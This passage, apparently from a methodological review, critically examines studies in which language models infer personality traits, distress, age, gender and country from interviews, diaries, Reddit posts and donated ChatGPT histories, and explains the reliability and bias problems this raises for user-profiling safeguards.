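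The same paper also contains some of the highest correlations in this literature. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini in two separate runs on 80% of the interviews and their questionnaire scores, then tested both versions on the remaining 20%. The better run for each trait reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.42 for neuroticism, but both runs gave slightly negative correlations for openness.

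These high figures may partly reflect differences between the five groups, which the main results pool. It is easy to tell from an interview whether someone is a firefighter or a first-year student. If half of the variation in conscientiousness came from differences between the groups' averages, a model that only identified each person's group and predicted that group's average would achieve a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, without detecting any differences between one firefighter and another.

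Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simpler model on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 after training on 82 people but only 0.48 after training on 414. A model should need far fewer examples to recognise firefighters than to learn subtle signs of personality. Zhu and colleagues give another possible reason why more data did not help, which is that they did not tune the model's settings.

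An earlier paper by the same group, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of only 0.07 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.48 in the October paper. Both papers applied the same kind of regression to embeddings from the same OpenAI model and trained on 80% of the interviews. With about 104 people in the test set, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Until someone repeats the work on new interviews, a developer shouldn't rely on the figure of 0.72.

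Two other studies from 2026 used questions designed to reveal personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each Big Five trait. One question for extraversion was whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations between the conversation scores and scores on a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

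Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for three of the traits because their average scores did not differ significantly. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, and two methods can have the same average while disagreeing about most individuals. Participants rated both sets of results as about equally accurate, but that isn't strong evidence either, since people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves.

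*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared writing prompts and scoring methods in a large sample. Prompts aimed at a particular trait worked better than generic ones. Scores from fine-tuned models matched self-reports most closely and those from prompted models least closely, although every method showed some validity.

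| Study | Text | Method | Questionnaire | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | One chat with an assessing chatbot | Prompted GPT-4 | 60 items | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Peters and colleagues | One chat with an assistant | Prompted GPT-4 | 60 items | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 short diary entries | Average of six prompted models | 81 items a day, on mental health problems | 0.32 to 0.61 |
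| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 items | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Zhu and colleagues, December 2025 | One interview | Prompted GPT-5 Mini | 10 items | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Zhu and colleagues, October 2026 | One interview | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 items | −0.14 to 0.72 |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The amount of text makes some difference. When Zhu, Jin and Coifman gave GPT-4.1 Mini the first 100 words of each interview, most of its correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words the best reached 0.22, and the full interview did no better. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study of Chinese counselling sessions in which the model needed at least 30% of a session to give stable predictions. But the diary entries gave better results than the Kent State interviews, even though they came to only about 1,800 words per person and the interviews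 averaged nearly 3,000.

The number of days covered may matter more than the number of words. Diaries kept over two weeks include good and bad days, which partly cancel out, while an interview captures one occasion. Zhu and colleagues (December 2025) describe a student whose interview was full of parties, group activities and friends because it took place around sorority recruitment. GPT-5 Mini rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but she had rated it at 2.0 herself. The model's rating seems to reflect an unusually sociable week rather than an outgoing personality. The number of days cannot be the whole explanation, because Wright and colleagues also got good results from the streams of thought.

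Personality can be read more accurately from text when the prompt invites people to describe themselves. Peters and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they assigned people to chatbots at random and everyone sent the same number of messages. However, people may have written longer messages when the chatbot asked about their lives, so the improvement could come partly from the amount of text. Chawota and colleagues looked at the content and found that trait-specific prompts worked better because they drew out more information about the trait.

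Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict ratings of the written answers themselves, instead of the writers' questionnaire scores. These predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.83 on average. So a model can be good at judging how conscientious an answer sounds but much worse at judging how conscientious its writer is. This suggests that systems are limited less by how badly they score messages than by how little the messages reveal about the user's traits, which a better model can't change.

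However, self-description does not explain the Kent State results. The interviewers asked people how they were coping and what had upset them recently. The answers should have revealed a good deal about neuroticism, but the correlations for that trait were close to zero.

The short questionnaire explains only a little of the low accuracy. It had two items per trait, and its reliability, estimated from how well those items agreed, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Even a perfect text score could correlate with the questionnaire at no more than the square root of that reliability, which is about 0.65 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. Correcting for this would raise the best result for conscientiousness from 0.25 to 0.30 (0.25 / 0.83) and would barely change a correlation near zero.

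How the researchers prepared the text may have done more harm. In the December 2025 study, they removed punctuation and "stopwords", common words that older text-analysis programs ignore. Standard lists of stopwords include "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not enjoy parties" would become "enjoy parties". However, in October 2026, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini the transcripts in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and the correlations were still weak.

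The choice of model does not explain the pattern either. GPT-4, the oldest of these models, reached 0.44 when it had asked the right questions, while GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. Wright and colleagues and Ringwald and colleagues both averaged several models, which cancels out some of each model's individual errors. Both teams also told the models to answer as if they were the participant, whereas the Kent State group asked for ratings of the speaker. Nobody has tried both procedures on the same texts. Running Wright and colleagues' method on the Kent State interviews, with separate results for each of the five groups, would show whether the difference comes from the texts or the scoring.

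For a safeguard that reads ordinary requests, the most relevant figure is still the 0.12 from chats with an assistant, even though that result came from an old model. The diaries and guided chats show how well newer models can read personality when people talk about themselves, which someone asking for help with a spreadsheet has no reason to do.

Weak scores would be more useful if a system could identify the more accurate ones. Matšenas and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's stated confidence in its personality estimates was poorly related to their accuracy. This is a further problem for SaplingGuard's rule for updating stored traits, because a wrong estimate with a high confidence rating could stay in a teenager's profile while the system rejects more accurate estimates with lower ratings.

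### Whether self-report is a fair yardstick

All of these correlations measure agreement with people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who thinks they are hardworking will probably tick "does a thorough job" and may also tell an interviewer many stories about working late. A model that took those stories at face value would agree with the questionnaire even if the person's colleagues considered them lazy. Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) therefore describe their scores as predictions of self-reported traits and not as direct measurements of personality. Matšenas and colleagues go further and call this kind of validation "inherently circular", because nobody can observe true personality directly.

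Self-report measures some attributes better than others. People usually know better than anyone else whether they feel anxious or hopeless, so self-report is a reasonable measure of distress. It is a worse measure of hostility or recklessness, since people may not notice these qualities in themselves or may not want to admit them. A service trying to identify users who might hurt someone would have particular reason to distrust a method validated only against self-report.

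Ratings by informants, such as friends, partners or relatives, can also be used to check text scores. Informants make mistakes too, but often different ones from those in self-reports. For example, they see how a person treats others but not what the person worries about in private. A text score that agrees with both informants and self-reports is less likely to reflect only the person's self-image. Park and colleagues compared their text scores with both in a 2015 Facebook study and found agreement.

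Ringwald and colleagues compare their average correlation of 0.42 with the 0.43 to 0.45 typically found between people's reports of their own problems and reports by someone who knows them. By that standard, the models did about as well as an acquaintance would.

A model's scores can agree with self-reports as closely as a friend's ratings do, yet be a less accurate measure of the person's traits. Suppose that self-reports correlate at 0.7 with the true trait, friends' ratings correlate at 0.6 with it, and the errors in the two are unrelated. Self-reports and friends' ratings would then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If a model's scores correlated at only 0.4 with the true trait, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.28 with self-reports. But if the scores also reflected people's mistaken beliefs about themselves, this could add another 0.14 and bring the total to 0.42, the same as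 for friends' ratings.

This distinction is easy to miss in reports of the research. University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a news article about the work by Wright and colleagues, begins by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends. Further down, it explains that the study compared the models' results with levels of agreement found in other studies, rather than testing the models against judgements by friends or family.

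Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment that did collect ratings from partners. The 155 Czech participants each wrote four letters of about 200 words, such as a complaint and an apology, and two outside raters judged the writers' personalities from the letters. Di Cursi and colleagues report that the partners and the outside raters did better than GPT-4, although the researchers who ran the experiment described ChatGPT's performance as competitive with that of human raters. GPT-4 also tended to rate people too favourably, and a model that does this could miss the users a safeguard is meant to find.

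Researchers can also check text scores against measures other than questionnaires. Wright and colleagues found that their models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. Ringwald and colleagues compared their models' scores with clinical interviews by doctoral trainees, and the scores for all five kinds of problem were related to the interviewers' findings.

They also checked whether the models' scores and the daily surveys had similar relationships with other measures, such as stress, impulsivity and trouble in relationships. The patterns were similar for three of the five kinds of problem, but not for anankastia (excessive rigidity and perfectionism) or antagonism (which includes hostility towards others). So the evidence that models and surveys measure the same thing is better for distress than for hostility.

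## Whether scores taken from text agree with one another

A developer who has no questionnaire answers from users can still compare text scores with each other. These checks are easy to run, but "agreement" can mean four different things, and scores can disagree for different reasons in each comparison.

| Comparison | What can make the scores differ |
|---|---|
| One text, scored twice by the same program | Randomness in the program |
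| One text, scored by two programs | Randomness, and differences in how the programs read the text |
| Two texts by one person in different settings | Randomness, misreadings of either text, topic, audience and the person's state |
| Texts by one person from different months | Randomness, misreadings, topic, audience, state and lasting change in the person |

Good results on one comparison don't carry over to the others.

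### One text, scored twice

Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o Mini three times on transcripts of interviews with 50 people about coping with stress. The ICCs for the Big Five ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues call this "high test-retest reliability", but each person gave only one interview. The ICCs therefore show that the model scores the same transcript consistently, but not that a second interview would produce similar scores.

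The ICCs also describe the average of three runs, which is steadier than a single run. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an ICC of 0.81 for the average of three runs implies about 0.59 for one run (0.81 / (3 − 2 × 0.81)). For the questionnaire item "has few artistic interests", the ICC falls from 0.61 to about 0.34. The lower figures would apply to a chatbot that scores each message once, as it arrives.

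Consistent ratings can still be wrong. The ICC for "is outgoing, sociable" was 0.93, one of the two highest among the ten items. But when three other models rated the full set of interviews, none of their ratings of that item correlated positively with people's own answers.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* tests repeatability on a much wider range of scores. Three models that accept audio, all now old, each rated 552 segments from 15 call-centre calls four times on 213 metrics, from simple counts to judgements about emotion and engagement. The single-run ICC was at least 0.9 for 126 metrics with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 88 with GPT-4o audio and 46 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 31 metrics reached that level with all three models.

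Counts and lengths were steady across repeated runs, but judgements about emotion often varied. The average ICC for emotion judgements was 0.78 with GPT-4o audio, 0.50 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.45, more than half of the variation in a score comes from the program scoring identical input differently. A user who sent the same upset message twice might trigger a safeguard only once. Averaging four runs raised the 0.45 to 0.63 but took four times as much computation.

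The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more repeatable scores than Gemini 2.0 Flash on most kinds of metric, but the average ICC for personalisation metrics, which are meant to capture a user's lasting style and preferences, fell from 0.98 to 0.85. A developer who upgrades the model behind a user profile would need to test repeatability again.

### One text, scored by two methods

Language models that each give consistent scores when rerun can still disagree with one another. Of the 31 call-centre metrics on which all three models reproduced their own scores almost perfectly, only nine had nearly the same values in every pair of models. For another five, every pair disagreed by more than the paper's limit for acceptable agreement. Averaging four runs increased the number of highly repeatable metrics to 89, but only 19 of those matched closely across all the models.

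Harry and colleagues compared two methods on Chameleon, a dataset they released in January 2026. It contains 5,001 Reddit posts from 1,667 users, with three posts per user, each from a different subreddit (a topic-based community). The median post is 186 words long. Every post has scores on 26 dimensions: the Big Five, ten values (such as security and tradition), five aspects of motivation and six kinds of risk-taking.

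The first method used SEANCE, a tool that turns each post into about 250 numbers by matching its words against dictionaries. The second used LangExtract, which had GPT-4o pick out revealing quotations and interpret them. In both, GPT-4o then used the results to answer 171 questionnaire items as if it had written the post. It had to answer every item, even though a short post about a breakup, for example, rarely shows how its author feels about gambling.

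SEANCE's and LangExtract's scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average, and at most 0.12 for any dimension. If the scores follow a bell curve, then of every 100 posts that SEANCE rated above average on a dimension, LangExtract would also rate about 52 above average, compared with 50 by chance.

Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, meaning the methods use the scales differently. But scores that differed only in level or spread would still correlate perfectly.

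The paper also reports that SEANCE's and LangExtract's 26-score profiles of the same post correlated at 0.71 on average, and takes this as a sign that both methods detect the same thing. However, its formula uses raw scores, and some scales run higher than others for almost everyone. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on gambling, for example. The paper prints the profiles of two real users as examples of the "Supportive-Conventional" and "Distressed-Vulnerable" types. Across the 13 personality, motivation and risk scores printed for both users, the two profiles correlate at 0.86. A correlation of 0.71 between two readings of the same post is therefore weak evidence that the methods detect the same thing. A better test would check whether the correlation falls when SEANCE's profile of one person's post is compared with LangExtract's profile of another person's.

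In LST terms, two scores for the same post should share the trait and the occasion effect, which together account for about 6% of the variation here. The rest is error, or something that only one method can detect. The correlation doesn't show which method is less reliable. If they are equally reliable, each has a reliability of 0.06. If LangExtract's reliability were as high as 0.72, SEANCE's would have to be about 0.005.

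### One person in different communities

In the January paper, Harry and colleagues mainly concluded that roughly a quarter of the variation in users' scores lies between people, and the rest lies within the same person across subreddits. The intraclass correlations averaged 0.26 with SEANCE and 0.28 with LangExtract. The between-person share needs checking, because having few posts per user can inflate it.

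Suppose the scores are pure noise with a variance of 1 and have nothing to do with who wrote the post. Some users will still have higher averages than others, just as some people who roll a die three times get a higher average. The variance of an average of *k* random scores is 1/*k*. A researcher who mistakes this for real variation between people would calculate

share between people = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + 1) = 1 / (*k* + 1).

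With three posts per user, the uncorrected ICC is 0.25 even when the scores are pure noise. The usual correction estimates how much the users' averages would vary through noise alone and subtracts it, which brings the ICC for pure noise to about zero.

The table shows what the uncorrected calculation would report for different true shares.

| True share between people | Uncorrected figure, 3 posts each | Uncorrected figure, 10 posts each |
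|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Whether this explains the January figures depends on how Harry and colleagues calculated them, and they do not give the estimator. They name a one-way random-effects model, which normally includes the correction. But they acknowledge in their limitations section that the variance of users' averages "includes sampling error", and they call 26% a likely upper bound. This suggests that they did not apply the correction.

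*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, November 2026), which has the same lead author as the January paper, provides better evidence. It reports corrected ICCs for the SEANCE scores on the Big Five. They were 0.022 for conscientiousness, 0.020 for openness, 0.019 for extraversion, 0.009 for agreeableness and −0.007 for neuroticism, with an average of 0.013. (An estimate can be negative when the true share is near zero.) Without the correction, these five values would be between 0.246 and 0.262. The January paper's SEANCE figures ran from 0.25 to 0.27 across all 26 dimensions. The missing correction therefore very probably accounts for nearly all of the 26%, although only the original code could settle it.

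The difference matters for profiling users from single posts. With an ICC of 0.26, about 58 of every 100 users who scored above average in one post would also score above average in another. With an ICC of 0.013, between 50 and 51 would, which is barely better than chance. With 1,667 users, each corrected ICC has a standard error of about 0.014, so none of the five is clearly different from zero.

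The 1% figure applies only to SEANCE, which relies on word lists and may be the weaker of the two methods. If the January figures for LangExtract also lacked the correction, its average of 0.28 corresponds to a true share of about 5%, and its highest, 0.31, to about 10%. A program that interprets quotations may therefore capture a little more about the author, but still not much from one post.

Harry and colleagues gave three reasons to think their low ICCs were not noise, but two of them are not evidence against noise. These are that the ICCs were very similar across the 26 dimensions and across both methods, whereas they expected noise to produce more scattered results. Noise would also produce similar ICCs, because the uncorrected calculation gives about 0.25 for noise of any kind, whatever the dimension or method, and with this many users chance would move the results away from 0.25 by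 only about 0.01.

Their third reason is stronger. Both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in communities about suicide and depression, and higher achievement scores to posts about personal finance, so the scores cannot be entirely noise. But the sizes of these effects differed between the methods. Finance posts scored higher on achievement than posts in a general discussion community by 0.15 points with SEANCE and 0.65 points with LangExtract. The effects may also reflect the topic more than the writer's state. Someone who asks how to pay off a loan will write about goals and saving because the question requires it, even if their ambitions have not changed.

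A single post scored this way is therefore very weak evidence of its author's lasting traits. The other 95% to 99% of the variation includes the effects of topic as well as "state", and the low agreement between the two methods suggests that a large part of it comes from scoring errors.

Harry and colleagues sorted the posts into six "archetypes" and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two of them and 50.7% had posts in three. They interpret this as the same person showing different sides in different places, but assigning each post one of six equally common labels at random would have given 97.2% and 55.6%.

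The archetypes were probably not equally common, and the paper does not give their sizes. Randomly assigned labels agree more often when one label is very common. If one archetype covered a third of the posts and the other five about 13% each, random labels would give 95.1% of users at least two archetypes and 49.8% three, very close to what the researchers found. Users' archetypes were therefore inconsistent, but the result does not show that users moved between them in any meaningful way.

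### Models that receive a profile

Harry and colleagues also tested how profiles affect AI models' answers. They put 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas to GPT-4o and two smaller open models, first without a profile and then with each of the six archetypes. Adding any profile changed the answers, but all six archetypes changed them by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that the models are "state-blind" and would answer a panicking user and a confident one in much the same way.

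The experiment does not test that, because its prompt instructed the model to be the person in the profile and "Respond authentically as this person". It therefore measured how well the models play a character, and a model could be poor at acting anxious but good at helping anxious people. Answers can also be equally far from the original answer and still differ from one another. The average similarity between answers for different archetypes was at most about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical. Interpreting that number requires knowing how similar two answers are when the same model gets the same profile twice.

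The other experiment used reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Three of them scored the same answers with and without a description of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores (ArmoRM) by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's (Skywork) by 1.12. Harry and colleagues warn that training could therefore favour or neglect vulnerable users by accident.

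However, the profile of a confident, ambitious user lowered Skywork's scores by 1.02 standard deviations, almost as much. The scores seem to have dropped mainly because a profile was present, whatever it contained. A drop that affects every answer equally may also do little harm, because training often compares several answers to the same request. A profile would do more harm if it changed which answer scored best, but an experiment with only one answer per question cannot detect that.

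In the November paper, Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the 1,667 Reddit users. When it worked from a fixed written profile of each user, 91% of the variation in its trait ratings came from differences between people. Adding the name of the subreddit lowered this to 80%, still far above the 1% in the real data. They conclude that fixed profiles make simulated people behave much too consistently.

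That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its ratings directly, while the real users' scores came from running their posts through SEANCE and GPT-4o. Any error in that process makes real people look less consistent than they are. For a fair comparison, the model would have to write posts as each user, and the researchers would have to score those posts the same way as the real ones.

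### One person, months apart

Scores that pool many posts are much steadier than scores from single posts. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such model, using the writing of 66,732 Facebook users. In *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* (2017), such language-based scores from one six-month period correlated with scores from the next at between 0.62, for neuroticism, and 0.74, for openness. The correlations were lower over longer gaps. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 71 to 77 of every 100 users who were above average on a trait in one period would be above average in the next.

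These results are compatible with Chameleon's. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for 5% of the variation in scores from single posts, the rough figure for LangExtract. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 40 posts would then correlate at about 0.68 from one period to the next, in the middle of the Facebook range. If the share were only 1.3%, as with SEANCE, it would take about 160 posts to reach the same correlation. The two projects used different websites and scoring methods, so this only shows that a single post can be nearly useless even when half a year of posts ranks people fairly consistently. Averaging helps only if lasting differences account for some of the variation, however little.

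Even the pooled scores contain a good deal of error. In the German panel, the estimated real stability of neuroticism over six months was 0.96. If these Facebook users were equally stable, a language score with a retest correlation of 0.62 would have a reliability of only about 0.65 (0.62 / 0.96). Very little of the disagreement between one half-year and the next would come from real personality change.

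Scores may also stay steady partly because people keep writing about the same subjects. A model that associates posts about children with agreeableness would give similar scores to a parent who posted about their children in both periods, whether or not that parent was agreeable.

The Facebook correlations were probably also helped by the setting, since Facebook users mostly write for the same friends all year. Chameleon deliberately includes posts by each user from three different communities. The Facebook correlations therefore show that scores last over time when the setting stays roughly the same, but a chatbot needs scores that also hold when the setting changes. *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (2015) separately examines the effects of the setting, the amount of text and the period it covers, using tweets, emails, blogs and online discussions.

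Chatbot users often change setting and topic together. Someone might spend March asking for help with spreadsheets and September asking about a divorce. A test of a chatbot's profiles should therefore compare conversations on different topics from different months. It should use enough of each to average out the error, and apply the correction for small samples.

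## What real chatbot histories reveal about their users

ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, and researchers have begun paying people to donate them. Donated histories are the closest available match for what a safety system would read. The people who wrote them wanted code, recipes or advice, and no researcher had asked them to describe themselves.

### Personality

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to place people at one of three levels on each Big Five trait. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the researchers work at ETH Zurich and that the participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom,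 also took a standard personality test.

The trained models did better than random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies they did not in others. Cögendez and colleagues highlight the result for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% better than the baseline.

Desmarais gives the accuracy as "up to 61%", but the article omits how many people were at each level, which readers need to judge that figure. Under a hypothetical division into equal thirds, guessing would be right 33% of the time, so 61% would be a large improvement. Under another, with everyone within one standard deviation of the average counted as "medium", about 68% of people would be medium, so a program that called everyone medium would be more accurate than the trained model.

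A relative gain such as 44% doesn't show how often the model is right. Starting from 33%, a gain of 44% brings accuracy to 48%, so the model would still be wrong about more than half of people. If scores follow a bell curve and people are divided into equal thirds, 48% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. That would be close to the 0.50 that Peters and colleagues found for extraversion when a chatbot was used specifically to assess people's personalities. The similarity is plausible because people usually describe themselves when they ask for relationship advice.

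The 44% may also be partly due to selection. Suppose researchers test 50 combinations of trait and topic on 100 people each, and none of the models predicts better than guessing. With a baseline of 33%, the best of the 50 would still appear to beat guessing by about 32% on average, just by chance. A developer would want to see the same gain for the same trait and topic in new users.

News reports of the study differ on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, whereas RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Both could be right if one list ranks traits by accuracy and the other by gain over the baseline. If most people are at the same level on a trait, a model can predict it accurately despite having learned little about it.

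Desmarais also reports that the model did best with longer histories, as the averaging formulas predict. But the amount a person writes is itself a weak indicator of their traits. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), participants' traits did not reliably predict how many messages they sent, how many questions they asked or how long they stayed. More extraverted people wrote slightly longer messages, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

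### Age, gender and country

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a model could infer basic facts that people had not stated. They used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. The histories appear to come from the same pool of 1,252 donors that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used to study health advice, so the two studies' samples are not independent.

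The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024, to remove every message in which someone stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages, with a short explanation each time.

The results are given as F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one number:

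F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

For men, a PPV of 0.79 and a sensitivity of 0.89 give an F1 of 0.84. If either number is close to zero, F1 is too, so a program can't get a high score for a small group by giving everyone that group's label or by labelling only the few clearest cases. High scores are easier to get for large groups, and calling everyone in this sample male would give men an F1 of 0.79. A weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size.

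| Group | People | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
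| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Llama's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Giving everyone the most common label would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional machine-learning model that Zaman and Garimella trained on features of the histories scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. Llama was much better than this model at identifying countries, but hardly better at identifying ages.

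Country is unusually easy to infer. Most people who write to a chatbot in Portuguese and live in one of these four countries live in Brazil, and the filter did not remove Portuguese. Local slang and currency also revealed where people lived. The researchers set out to test whether deleting self-descriptions anonymises chat histories, and the result suggests that it does not. The result is weaker evidence about safety-relevant attributes such as distress, which have no cue equivalent to a national language.

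For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers repeated the test on Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for education (0.78) and age (0.54), but Google searches were better for income (0.62 against 0.56). Education and income are among the circumstances that lowered safety ratings in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, so they might be useful to a safety system. The weighted F1 for gender was 0.88, but this is hard to compare with the 0.76 in the full sample because 174 of the 212 were men, and calling everyone male would have scored about 0.74.

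### How much history a correct answer needs

Llama guessed each person's traits 20 times, using the first 5% of their history, then the first 10%, and so on. Zaman and Garimella recorded how much of the history Llama had seen when its answer became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% for both country and gender, and 70% for age. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a median history of 427 messages for the same donors, so 5% is about 21 messages and 70% is about 300.

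These figures make the task look easier than it is because they exclude users for whom the final inference was wrong, which for age is about half the sample. A service that waited for 300 messages would still misjudge many users, and it could not tell which of its settled answers were wrong.

An early correct answer may also reflect a default. The median was 5% for men and 20% for women. A program that labelled everyone male would be correct about every man from his first message and would never change its answer, even though it used no information from the messages. Llama probably identified men quickly partly because it also defaulted to male.

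### Errors that fall on particular groups

Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and recognised only half as women. A safeguard that relied on these classifications to add pregnancy warnings to medical advice only for women would have missed half the women in this sample. Llama identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share of older users it would identify is probably below about 5%.

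Zaman and Garimella looked for the causes in 600 of the explanations that Llama gave. They found four recurring stereotypes:

- questions about technical subjects come from men;
- people with technical skill live in Western countries;
- people who write fluent English are American;
- people with contemporary interests are young.

Women who asked about Linux or finance were therefore likely to be labelled male, and people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software were placed in younger age brackets. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but here the errors fit the explanations. In one run, Llama named a country outside the four for 124 people, and 113 of these answers were the United States or the United Kingdom.

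The sensitivities in the table imply about 200 wrong answers on country, and India's PPV implies that about 60 people from elsewhere were labelled Indian. Some of them were probably Pakistani, since India and Pakistan share languages and much else. Most misplaced users were therefore not necessarily taken for Westerners.

A stereotype can raise a program's overall score while making it worse for some people. Two-thirds of the donors were men, so guessing "male" for anyone who asked about programming would often have been right, but it would have been wrong for women who write code. More history won't necessarily help these women, because averaging removes only errors that vary from one conversation to the next. A woman who works as a software engineer asks about software every week, so each conversation adds the same misleading evidence.

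The study used one older model, and newer models may rely less on these shortcuts. Developers can check this by reporting sensitivity for each group, as Zaman and Garimella did. Users over 45 made up only 6% of the sample, so the weighted F1 of 0.51 for age does not show that the model failed with all of them.

### Reading a disclosure and inferring a trait

When a user writes "my therapist cancelled again", a system only has to understand the sentence to learn that they are in therapy. To conclude from a month of curt messages that the same user is neurotic, it would also need curtness to be a reliable sign of neuroticism. A privacy study may count both as inference, but the two conclusions can be wrong for different reasons and deserve different amounts of trust.

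*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy figures that help separate the two. In its 240 simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played people whose profiles came from a US national health survey, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to recover 21 profile attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

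It found enough evidence to guess at 43% of the attributes, and its top guess was right 76.5% of the time. About a third of each profile could therefore be recovered from one conversation. The accuracy varied greatly from one attribute to another:

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 61 | 100% |
| Mental health conditions | 234 | 95% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93% |
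| Counselling in the past year | 223 | 92% |
| Level of psychological distress | 230 | 65% |
| How often depressed | 152 | 51% |
| How often they get emotional support | 164 | 40% |

People tend to state facts such as marriage or counselling outright. How often someone gets support is a matter of degree, so GPT-5.4 had to interpret what they said. Distress had three levels, each with 80 of the profiles, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. GPT-5.4 managed 65%, even though the simulated users had instructions to let their distress level shape their mood. (If all three guesses count, its accuracy rises to 99.6%, but three guesses at a three-level scale are bound to include the answer.)

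The simulated users do not talk quite like real ones. Wang and colleagues compared the transcripts with a collection of real counselling sessions and found that GPT-5.4 could guess at about nine attributes per conversation in both, but the attributes differed. It found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real sessions, and evidence of age in 47% of the simulated conversations and 88% of the real sessions. The real sessions came without profiles, so nobody could check whether the guesses about those clients were correct.

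Wang and colleagues also report that severely distressed simulated users revealed no more about themselves than mildly distressed ones. This may be because the instructions told every simulated user that they were "going through a difficult period". Real users who are doing well may have much less to say about their mental health.

A system can read a disclosure correctly and still store it in a form that becomes outdated. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about 766 of the donors. It saved over 95% of these entries without a request from the user. Some turned a passing complaint into a description of the person, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". The entry has no end date, so it will be wrong once the cough clears up.

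The problem may be less common than the examples suggest. Only 125 of the entries (under 2%) concerned symptoms. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in the conversations but 4% of those in memory, so ChatGPT seems not to have saved most of them. Zaman and Hoque did not count the outdated entries, and OpenAI has since introduced a new memory system.

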